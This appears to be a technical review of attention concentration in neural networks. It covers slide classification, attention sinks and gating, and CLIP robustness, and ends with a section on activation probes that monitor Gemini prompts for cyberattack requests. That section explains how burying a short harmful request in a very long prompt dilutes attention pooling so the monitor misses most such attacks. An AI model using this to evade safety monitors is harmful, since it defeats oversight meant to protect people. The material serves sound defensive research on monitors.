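In *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how concentrated attention is on tissue slides by adding up each slide's attention weights from highest to lowest. With the gated operator of Ilse and colleagues, the top ten weights added up to more than 0.85 in all three collections they tested: CAMELYON16, BRACS (breast tissue) and LBC (private). Most tumours cover far more than ten tiles (129 of the 155 tumour slides in CAMELYON16 contain between 10 and 20,000 tumour tiles), so the model usually gives little weight to most of the evidence.

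The paper links concentration to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training slides that do not carry over to new ones. During training on LBC, the error on held-out slides was higher when the attention weights had lower entropy, meaning that the weight was concentrated on fewer tiles. *AEM* (Zhang, Shui and colleagues, 2024) also found on LBC that the model classified slides with higher attention entropy more accurately, and that training runs with higher entropy tended to produce better classifiers.

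These correlations do not establish that concentration causes errors. Entropy and overfitting could both change during training without affecting each other. A slide with many abnormal tiles gives attention more relevant tiles to spread across and is probably also easier to classify, so entropy and accuracy would rise together even if concentration were harmless. A better test is to spread the attention deliberately and see whether accuracy improves.

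### Spreading attention during training

The 2023 paper spreads attention by masking during training. It sets each of the ten highest weights to zero with a fixed probability, then rescales the rest to sum to one. If the top ten hold 85 per cent of the weight and all ten are masked, every other weight grows by a factor of about 6.7, and the model has to classify the slide from tiles that had received little weight. Masking all ten every time would remove key evidence and make the pooled vectors in training differ from those in later use, when masking is off.

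The method assumes that every positive slide still has tumour tiles left after masking. If a slide has only one tumour tile and training masks it, the model trains on healthy tissue labelled "tumour". The paper combines masking with several attention branches because tumour tiles vary in appearance and a single branch tends to find only some kinds. A penalty discourages the branches from attending to the same tiles.

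The 2024 paper needs only one extra term in the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_i a_i\log a_i$$

The sum is the negative entropy, so reducing the loss spreads the attention. If $\lambda$ is too large, the result approaches mean pooling, which does badly when tumours are small. On CAMELYON16, mean pooling had an F1 of 57.7, compared with 90.3 for max pooling, 91.4 for ordinary attention and 95.1 for attention with the entropy term. The researchers therefore chose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out slides.

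### A sigmoid in place of the exponential

Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, attribute the concentration to the exponential in the softmax. They replace it with a normalised sigmoid:

$$a_i=\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j\sigma(s_j)},\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so a tile that already has a high score gains little from a higher one.

Their theorem concerns slides with $h$ strong tiles, whose scores lie between $\tau$ and $\tau+\gamma$, and weak tiles with scores of $-\tau$ or less. The normalised sigmoid never gives one strong tile more than $1+e^{-\tau}$ times the weight of another, and never gives a weak tile more than $e^{-\tau}/h$. Suppose we want a softmax with temperature $T$ to keep the ratio between strong tiles at or below $\kappa$ and each weak tile's weight at or below $\varepsilon$. To do so for every such slide, it needs

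$$T\ge\frac{\gamma}{\log\kappa}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T\le\frac{2\tau}{\log(1/\varepsilon-1)-\log h}$$

If the first limit is higher than the second, no single temperature works. For example, ten strong tiles might have scores between 3 and 6, and the weak tiles scores of −3 or less. The normalised sigmoid keeps the strong tiles' weights within 5 per cent of one another and each weak tile's weight below 0.5 per cent. To match this, a softmax would need a temperature of at least 65 to keep the strong tiles' weights that close, and at most 2 to keep the weak tiles' weights that small.

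The theorem limits the weight of each weak tile but not the total weight of all weak tiles. Suppose ten tiles on the median CAMELYON16 slide score 6 and the other 5,127 score −3. The ten strong tiles get 94 per cent of the weight under a softmax, but only 4 per cent under the normalised sigmoid. The full ASMIL model applies the sigmoid to attention over a small set of trained summary vectors instead of thousands of tiles, which should reduce this dilution of the strong tiles' weight.

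### When the sigmoid caps an outlier

An outlier's sigmoid is at most 1, so its weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(s_j)}$$

This is a tight limit only if the other sigmoids add up to a substantial number. The table shows the weight of a single outlier with a score of 10 when all the other elements have the same score:

| Score of the others | Weight among 196 patches | Weight among 5,137 tiles |
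|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| −5 | 43% | 2.8% |
| −10 | 99% | 81% |
| −15 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

Even in the first row, a softmax over 196 patches would give the outlier 99 per cent of the weight. Softmax weights depend only on the gaps between scores, whereas normalised sigmoid weights also depend on the scores' level. At very low scores, $\sigma(s)$ is almost equal to $e^s$, so the normalised sigmoid behaves like a softmax. It would therefore give little protection against a high-scoring ink smear in a classifier that has learned to score healthy tissue at −10.

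### Why the sigmoid stays out of the final classifier

The flat top of the sigmoid makes training difficult. For the normalised sigmoid, the derivative of the pooled vector $z$ with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_i}=a_i\,\bigl(1-\sigma(s_i)\bigr)\,(v_i-z)$$

The softmax derivative is the same but lacks the middle factor, which is only 0.0025 at a score of 6. Under the sigmoid, a tile with a high score therefore receives almost no correction, even if the score is wrong. When Ye and colleagues used the sigmoid in the live model, the F1 on CAMELYON16 fell from 96.5 to 92.0. They also tried a trainable mixture of sigmoid and softmax, which became almost pure softmax.

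ASMIL instead puts the sigmoid in a second copy of the attention module, called the anchor. After each training step, the anchor's parameters $\theta'$ move slightly towards the live model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta'\leftarrow m\,\theta'+(1-m)\,\theta$$

where $m$ is between 0 and 1. An extra loss term pulls the live attention weights towards the anchor's. Its gradient with respect to a live score is the live weight minus the anchor's weight. If a tile has 60 per cent of the weight in the live model and 10 per cent in the anchor, training lowers its live score. The anchor also steadies the attention, which Ye and colleagues found could shift substantially on the same slide from one pass through the training data to the next.

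ASMIL discards the anchor after training, and the classifier uses an ordinary softmax. Training discourages concentration on familiar kinds of tissue, but the sigmoid's cap does not apply to new slides, so an unfamiliar tile can still receive most of the weight.

### Results, and what produced them

Ye and colleagues compared the methods using the same pretrained network to compute the tile vectors. The figures are F1 scores:

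| Method | CAMELYON16 | CAMELYON17 | BRACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 91.4 | 52.2 | 68.0 |
| Masking and several branches | 95.4 | 56.2 | 72.2 |
| Entropy term | 94.7 | 64.7 | 74.2 |
| ASMIL | 96.5 | 68.9 | 78.1 |

On CAMELYON17, ASMIL beats the best earlier method by 4.2 points, a relative gain of 6.49 per cent. The test slides came from hospitals that supplied no training slides, so the gain supports the idea that these remedies help a model generalise. ASMIL's lead in F1 was smaller, between 0.4 and 2.3 points, when the tile vectors came from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

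Much of the improvement seems to come from steadier attention. Adding an anchor with an ordinary softmax to the standard model raised F1 on BRACS from 68.0 to 75.1. Switching the anchor to the normalised sigmoid added only 0.2 points, and the pattern was the same on both CAMELYON collections. In the full ASMIL model, the sigmoid raised F1 on BRACS from 75.9 to 78.1, but the standard deviation between runs was about 3 to 4 points.

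Raising the temperature to spread the anchor's attention lowered the F1 on BRACS from 75.9 with the ordinary softmax to 66.7 at a temperature of 2, 71.2 at 4 and 68.8 at 8. More even attention therefore does not by itself improve results, and the correlations between entropy and accuracy are a poor guide to how much spreading a model needs.

### Why transformers put weight on uninformative tokens

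A more specific explanation for concentration in transformers is that it lets a head leave a token's vector almost unchanged. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) examined the language model BERT and found a head that gave almost all its weight to the marker that separates sentences. The marker's value vector was close to zero, so the head's output was too. A transformer adds the output of each attention block to the token's existing vector, so a head with an output near zero adds little to that vector.

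This is useful because many heads do a specialised job that is irrelevant to most tokens. Such a head cannot give every token a weight of zero, but it can put 99 per cent of the weight on a sink whose value vector is zero. The output is then 1 per cent of what the other tokens would produce on their own.

An attention map alone is misleading about such a token, which has a high weight but supplies almost none of the head's output. The token still matters, because deleting it would make the output 100 times larger.

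The same account explains why these models contain extreme values. Among 128 tokens with otherwise equal scores, a sink's score must exceed the others by 9.4 to take 99 per cent of the weight and by 11.8 to take 99.9 per cent. An output of exactly zero would need an infinite lead, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Normalisation shrinks large vectors before the model computes the scores, so the previous layer has to produce extreme values to create the lead. In the BERT layers that Bondarenko and colleagues studied, more than 97 per cent of these values were at separator markers, full stops and commas. In a vision transformer, they were mostly at uninformative patches, such as background.

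An and colleagues interpret sinks as scaling factors rather than as a fixed offset that the network adds to every output. They found that the sinks' share of the weight varied between 20 and 95 per cent across heads and tokens, which suggests that the sinks' effect adapts to the context. Their comparison of five forms of attention also favoured scaling.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports part of this account with a proof. It considers tasks in which a model must output a constant default until a recognisable trigger appears, then compute something from the context, and it proves that a softmax model can only do this by forming a sink. Small trained models formed sinks as predicted, and the sinks disappeared when softmax was replaced with ReLU attention, which does not force the weights to sum to one. The result does not mean that every head needs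 a sink. In one of the trained models, a head gave almost no weight to the first token while others developed clear sinks there.

### Clipped softmax and gates

If heads use sinks to produce an output of zero, giving them an easier way to do so should make the sinks disappear. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

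$$a_i'=\mathrm{clip}\bigl((\zeta-\gamma)\,a_i+\gamma,\;0,\;1\bigr),\qquad \zeta\ge1,\ \gamma\le0$$

With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, every weight below 2.9 per cent becomes exactly zero. If 128 tokens share the weight equally, each gets 0.8 per cent, so the head outputs zero. Longer texts need a smaller cutoff because their average weight is lower.

Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. A small trained function computes this number from the vector of the token being updated. When the number is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of its attention weights.

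The researchers trained three small models with each design. They also measured performance after rounding the models' numbers to 8 bits, which saves memory and energy but allows only 256 levels. If the largest value is 735, levels spaced evenly from −735 to 735 are almost 6 apart, so most ordinary values round to zero. The figures for BERT and OPT (another language model) are perplexities, where lower is better. The figures for the vision transformer (ViT) are accuracies on ImageNet.

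| Model | Attention | Full precision | Largest value | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.2 |
| OPT | Clipped | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.2 |
| OPT | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.0 |
| ViT | Standard | 80.8% | 359 | 69.2% |
| ViT | Clipped | 80.9% | 73.7 | 79.8% |
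| ViT | Gated | 81.0% | 79.8 | 79.8% |

Both designs greatly reduced the extreme values, though clipping made OPT worse for reasons the researchers could not explain. In a further test on BERT, when clipping allowed weights of exactly one but not exactly zero, the largest value was still 741. This supports their account and suggests that the reduction depends on weights of exactly zero. The harm in these models came mostly from rounding, since the standard versions worked about as well as the others at full precision.

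### Gates in larger language models

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 gating designs in models with up to 15 billion parameters. Without a gate, the first token of a text received 46.7 per cent of the attention weight on average, and 83 per cent in one layer. The table compares several gates in the 15-billion-parameter model. The largest value is an average over layers.

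| Gate | First token's share | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row strongly supports Bondarenko and colleagues' account. A gate that cannot close leaves the sink almost intact, while an otherwise identical gate that can close removes most of it. Gates also seem to help in ways other than removing sinks, because the gate that could not close still achieved almost half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the extra nonlinear step that a gate adds.

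The gate shared by all heads and the gate on the values greatly reduced the extreme values but left the first token with about 30 per cent of the weight. Sinks therefore do not depend on extreme values, even though the two usually occur together.

Removing the sinks made little difference on texts of the lengths used in training. On RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, the standard model scored 79.5 at 32,000 tokens and the gated one 79.8. Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens, without further training, by changing how the models represent position. At that length, the standard model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. The researchers suggest, without proof, that the standard model relied on its sinks to control its attention and that the sinks adapted poorly to the change. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*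 (2026) cautions that neither the length nor the architecture in this experiment matches those of the models companies now deploy.

### Adding one to the denominator

A third remedy changes only the denominator of the softmax. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) credits it to Miller, who proposed it in 2023:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator has the same effect as adding an element with a score of 0 and a value of 0. If 100 tokens all score −10, their weights add up to only 0.5 per cent, so the head contributes almost nothing. If they all score 0, the weights add up to 99 per cent, and the result is close to an ordinary softmax. Su and colleagues report that this change reduced the first token's share of attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent. They also report that sinks do not appear in models that replace the softmax with separate sigmoids or with a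 function that can return zero. They regard these experiments as causal evidence that requiring the weights to sum to one produces sinks.

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a version in which training sets the extra term. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes this term as $e^b$, in effect, with a trained number $b$ in place of Miller's fixed zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the result is an ordinary softmax multiplied by a gate. If $Z=\sum_j e^{s_j}$, then

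$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{Z+e^{b}}=\frac{e^{s_i}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^b}=\frac{e^{s_i}}{Z}\cdot\sigma(\log Z-b)$$

This gate depends on the same scores as the attention weights, so an outlier with a very high score opens it. The gate of Qiu and colleagues depends on the token being updated, so it can stay closed regardless of the other tokens' scores.

The remedy may also work in models that are already trained. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FROST*, added it to reasoning models and fine-tuned them on mathematics problems. Kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate a distribution, fell by 91 per cent, but the largest value fell by only 16 per cent. The models became more accurate and used 70 per cent fewer tokens. The comparison was with the models before fine-tuning, so training on the mathematics problems may account for much of that change.

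These remedies remove the need for a sink, but none of them stops a harmful outlier from dominating, whether it gained its high score by accident or attack. If one of 196 patches scores 10 and the others score 0, the high-scoring patch gets 99.1 per cent of the weight under ordinary softmax, clipped softmax with $\gamma=-0.03$, and softmax with an added one. A gate shrinks the whole output without changing the outlier's share of it.

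### Heads that fixate on blank regions

Attention to uninformative patches can accompany greater robustness. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images. The paper measured how much each head in FARE's first attention block contributed to accuracy under attack, using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a head to different combinations of the others. The heads that helped most gave much of their weight to plain white regions, often in the background. The few heads that reduced robustness had more diffuse attention that followed the objects in the image.

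As a result, the output of FARE's first attention block hardly depends on the image. For both FARE and CLIP, the researchers compared the block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.95 for FARE and 0.37 for CLIP. They suggest that small changes to pixels have relatively little effect on areas that are almost white, so a block that attends to these areas passes on less of the attacker's noise.

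Fine-tuning changed the whole network, so the attention maps alone could not show that this pattern makes FARE robust. Nie and colleagues therefore transferred parts of FARE into CLIP and tested the result on photographs of everyday objects with faint adversarial changes. CLIP's accuracy rose from zero to 55.0 per cent with FARE's first layer, which turns patches into vectors, and to 80.7 per cent with FARE's first attention block as well. Replacing later layers added little.

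They then left CLIP's weights unchanged, blurred the input slightly, and replaced the output of the first attention block with FARE's output for a plain white image, so the block produced the same vectors for every picture. Across 16 image collections, the modified CLIP was 55.6 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 52.8 per cent for FARE. On clean images, the modified CLIP scored 64.5 per cent, FARE 56.2 and the original CLIP 69.8.

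This experiment is good evidence that a constant output from the first block improves robustness to faint changes. It does not show that white regions are special, because the modified block ignores the image. The benefit varies between image collections. In a related test without the blur, a fixed output raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 44.2 per cent on everyday objects. On satellite images, it raised accuracy under attack only to 1.8 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 54.8 to 42.2 per cent.

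The attacks in these tests made small changes across the whole image. An attacker who can paste a patch into the image isn't limited to small changes, and a bright white patch might draw most of the attention of the heads that make FARE robust to faint noise. In the modified CLIP, a patch could not affect the output of the first attention block, which is fixed, but it could still dominate the attention in later layers.

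## A monitoring case: pooling over very long prompts

Companies that offer language models try to detect requests for help with serious crimes, such as breaking into computer networks. A second language model could check every prompt, but this might double the cost. An activation probe is far cheaper because it is a small classifier that uses vectors the language model has already computed, one for each token in the prompt. The probe classifies the prompt as a whole, so it has to pool these vectors, and a prompt can now have a million tokens.

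Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested how well different pooling rules work on prompts of this length. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed with Gemini. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using vectors from a layer halfway through the model.

The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. To make long test prompts, the researchers added code from software repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request was a tiny part of the text, placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

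### Four rules and a threshold

Let $s_i$ be the score of token $i$ and $v_i$ its value, which here is a single number that should be high if the token suggests an attack. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the four main pooling rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_{\text{mean}}&=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i, & f_{\text{att}}&=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}},\\[4pt]
f_{\text{max}}&=\max_i v_i, & f_{\text{roll}}&=\max_t\frac{\sum_{i=t-9}^{t}e^{s_i}v_i}{\sum_{i=t-9}^{t}e^{s_i}}
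\end{aligned}
$$

The last rule, rolling-window attention, computes an attention average over every run of ten adjacent tokens and keeps the highest average. In the mean probe, each token's value is a weighted sum of its vector's coordinates. The other probes first pass each vector through a small neural network, and they usually have ten heads, though these formulas show only one.

The probe flags a prompt if the pooled number exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on a separate set of short prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

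### Errors on long prompts

Some probes used one pooling rule in training and another in testing, so the table lists both.

| Pooling in training | Pooling in testing | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
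| Maximum | Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling window | Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Rolling window | Maximum | 8.1% | 1.7% | 1.85% |
| Attention, with long prompts | Attention | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Attention pooling worked about as well as the other rules on short attacks, but it missed 87.9 per cent of the long ones and flagged no harmless long prompts. These results, from a table by Kramár and colleagues, conflict with their statement that attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms. In the same passage, they recommend a maximum because it prevents dilution, an explanation that fits these results better.

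Dilution could cause these misses. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each with a score 3 points above the rest. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request gets 69 per cent of the attention weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets 0.2 per cent and would need a lead of 9.1 points to get half. Training on short prompts does little to teach the network such a large lead.

However, the pooled score may still reflect an attack that the monitor misses. The table reports errors at a single threshold, chosen on short prompts. If an attack still raises the score slightly, a lower threshold for long prompts might catch it.

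### Why a maximum raises false alarms

A maximum has the reverse problem with length. Adding text cannot lower it, as with the monotone malware detector, but each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in a million has a value above the threshold, independently of the others. The probe would then flag 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens, but 59 per cent of those with 900,000.

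Training probably also hurt the probe that flagged 44.0 per cent. Tokens with low scores had almost no weight during training, so there was little pressure to keep their values low. The maximum ignores the scores, so any of those values can determine whether a prompt is flagged. When Kramár and colleagues used the maximum in training too, the probe flagged only 7.8 per cent of harmless long prompts. But this result is fragile, because a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1 per cent, and probes tested with a maximum varied widely between training runs.

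Two studies of other tasks also suggest that taking the maximum works well only if the token values were trained for it. Both measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a probe to the last token of each text. Applying it to every token and taking the maximum was worse than using the last token alone in all six cases, by up to 0.10. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tried to detect false statements made up by language models. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings when applied to the raw vectors, but better in all twelve after a trained network had processed each token separately.

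The 44.0 per cent also depends heavily on how the researchers weighted the two kinds of error. In an alternative analysis, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50 times as much as a missed attack. The attention-trained probe with a maximum then flagged 3.8 per cent of harmless long prompts and missed 2.2 per cent of long attacks. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.4 per cent and missed 10.0 per cent, so neither probe was better on both measures. Ordinary attention still missed 92.2 per cent of long attacks.

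### Ten adjacent tokens

The rolling window is a compromise between averaging over the whole prompt and taking the maximum over single tokens. Tokens outside the window don't affect the weights inside it, so a long prompt cannot dilute a short request. But several adjacent tokens usually need high values to change the classification. In a ten-token window with equal attention scores, one token with a value of 10 and nine with a value of 0 average to 1, whereas a plain maximum would return 10. Reaching a threshold of 5 would take five tokens with a value of 10.

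This protection depends on fairly even scores. Within a window of ten, a token that scores 2.2 points above the others gets half the weight, and one that scores 6.8 points above gets 99 per cent. The window removes the effect of prompt length, but one token can still determine the verdict if both its score and its value are high.

The results also suggest that much of the benefit comes from training with windows. A probe trained this way did almost as well when, in testing, the researchers replaced the window with a plain maximum. On long attacks, the miss rates of the probes trained only on short prompts are all multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 prompts. If so, the window missed seven attacks and the maximum four, too small a difference to rank them. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the window had the lower overall error 48 per cent of the time,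 close to chance. With 20 heads the window made more difference, reducing false alarms on long prompts from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent but raising misses from 0 to 5.2 per cent.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. It averages a probe's outputs over 16 adjacent tokens during training so that one spuriously high token cannot flag a whole conversation. The paper also tests a training loss that gives more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. With every probe set to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, either change alone reduced the share of harmful exchanges that got through, and using both reduced it most.

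He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that such probes still rely too much on a few words, because harmless conversations between experts contain the same technical terms as dangerous requests. Their rule averages the eight highest-scoring windows instead of concentrating on the highest one. On questions about chemical weapons, they compared the rules using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. With one Llama model, rolling-window attention scored 70.1, Cunningham and colleagues' method 78.9 and the new rule 81.0. The order was the same for two other models, where the new rule beat Cunningham and colleagues' method by 2.1 and 1.2 points.

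The gain may not come from requiring more evidence, because neighbouring windows overlap. A single extreme token belongs to 16 windows and can raise all eight of the highest. To require separate pieces of evidence, the rule would have to choose windows that do not overlap.

### Training on long prompts instead

Attention pooling can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe this way, and it missed 1.3 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts. It presumably learned to score the important tokens further above the rest. When a prompt grows from 1,000 tokens to 900,000, a token's lead over the others must grow by about 6.8 points for it to keep the same share of the weight.

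Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the vectors for all the long prompts do not fit in the processors' memory and the system has to keep moving data in and out. The rolling window achieved similar results without any long training examples. Its weighted error across all the tests was 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.38 per cent for attention trained on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the prompts directly, had an overall error of 2.04 per cent, but it missed 6.1 per cent of the long attacks and cost over 10,000 times as much to run as a probe.

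Running cost hardly matters in the choice between pooling rules. If $z_n$ is the attention average after $n$ tokens, the next token changes it to

$$z_{n+1}=z_n+a_{n+1}(v_{n+1}-z_n),\qquad a_{n+1}=\frac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}e^{s_i}}$$

Adding an element shifts the average by the element's weight times its distance from the current average. For each head, the probe only has to store the current average and the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. A rolling window also needs little memory, since it only has to store the last ten tokens and the highest result so far.

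### Where in the text the evidence lies

Attention pooling does well when the training and test texts are similar. On a set of short classification tasks, such as recognising political news, Kramár and colleagues found that its median AUROC was 0.983, slightly above the 0.979 for both the maximum and the rolling window.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had also found that averages beat maxima on fairly short texts. They used probes to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Of the six rules they compared, attention did best overall, closely followed by the mean and a softmax that uses the same number as score and value. The maximum and a maximum over plain averages of 40 adjacent tokens did worse. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation,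 so a rule that keeps only one part loses necessary context.

Even so, a single word could change the attention probe's classification. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares last-token, mean and attention pooling on the same Llama model for three behaviours. The results support the idea that the best pooling rule depends on where the evidence lies. For high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, the best AUROC was 0.774 with the mean, 0.755 with attention and 0.687 with the last token.

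The order changed for sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word or number. The last token scored 0.879, and the mean did worst because it diluted that difference among many identical words. Attention scored close to the last token. In one example it put 38 per cent of its weight on the token with the answer, so concentrating on a single token helped.

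Using only the last token works poorly when the evidence can appear anywhere in a long text. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) used probes on a model's written reasoning to predict whether its answer would be harmful. The average AUROC was 0.925 with max pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.720 with the last token. Max pooling beat mean pooling in only 18 of 28 combinations of model and training data, so choosing between them mattered much less than using the whole text.

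Concentration can also hurt on ordinary text. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained probes to recognise properties of children's stories, such as topic and writing style. They report that softmax pooling was "often fixating on only a single token", while the plain average did poorly, probably because it included too many uninformative tokens. A weighted sum without the softmax worked best by far, with weights proportional to the scores instead of growing exponentially with them.
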